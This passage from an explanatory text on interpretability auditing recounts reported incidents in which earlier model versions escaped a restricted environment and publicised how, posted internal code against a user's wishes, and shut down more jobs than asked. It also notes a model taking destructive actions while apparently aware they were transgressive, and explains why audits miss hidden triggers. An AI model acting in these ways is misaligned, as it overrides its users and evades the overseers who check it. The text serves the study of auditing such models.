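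The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists some actions by earlier versions of the model. One escaped from a restricted environment and explained how on public websites. One posted internal code publicly against the user's wishes, and one shut down more jobs than the user had asked. Records of the model's actions are enough to identify all of these incidents. The feature analysis also showed that features for concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were involved, which helps in judging whether the actions were simple mistakes.

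In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A feature's label alone can't support the claim about awareness, because a feature for wrongdoing might fire whenever the text describes a forbidden action, whoever carries it out. A stronger test would use two tasks that differ only in whether the user has authorised a deletion, and check whether the feature fires only in the unauthorised one. Ablating the feature would then show whether it affects the model's decision.

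Anthropic has done this for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in the activations, even when the model's text didn't mention a test, and then studied the effect of suppressing them. Such an experiment needs the random comparison from step 5. If harmful actions rose from 2 to 8 per cent after suppression, but a random change of the same size raised them to 7 per cent, evaluation awareness would explain very little of the rise.

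Outsiders can't repeat these analyses, because Anthropic doesn't release the models' weights. Readers of a system card therefore have to rely on Anthropic's choice of features to report and its labels for them.

### Why finding nothing proves little

An audit may also find no suspicious unit, possibly because none of its inputs activated one. If a behaviour occurs on one input in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example. A sample of about 300,000 would reduce this to 5 per cent, but only if it resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. For example, a dataset of any size will miss the bullfrog trigger if it contains no smiley emojis.

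The unit may also be one that nobody inspected. The autoencoders described earlier for Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 features for a single layer. If three of them take part in a behaviour and someone reads 500 at random, the chance of seeing any of the three is about 2 per cent. Searching the labels for words like "deception" is faster, but it fails if the label is wrong or the relevant feature is in another layer. It also can't find anything in the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves out.

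Sometimes an effect is spread across many units. Suppose a trigger raises the activations of 100 units by 0.5 each, and each unit adds a tenth of its activation to the score of the wrong class. That score rises by 5, which may easily change the answer. If these units normally vary between 0 and 10, nobody will notice the change in any one of them, and ablating one removes only a hundredth of the effect. An autoencoder might represent the pattern as a single feature or miss it, as most designs missed most of the known directions in artificial data.

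A negative result becomes more informative when the auditor knows how often the method finds faults that are really there. Planting triggers in a copy of the model is one way to estimate this. Suppose the auditor puts the chance of a hidden trigger at 10 per cent, and the method reveals such triggers 49 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

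(0.10 × 0.51) / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90) = 5.4 per cent

The search has roughly halved the risk. But if the method can't reveal a type of trigger, as the nine methods of 2023 couldn't reveal styles, the chance of that type would still be 10 per cent.
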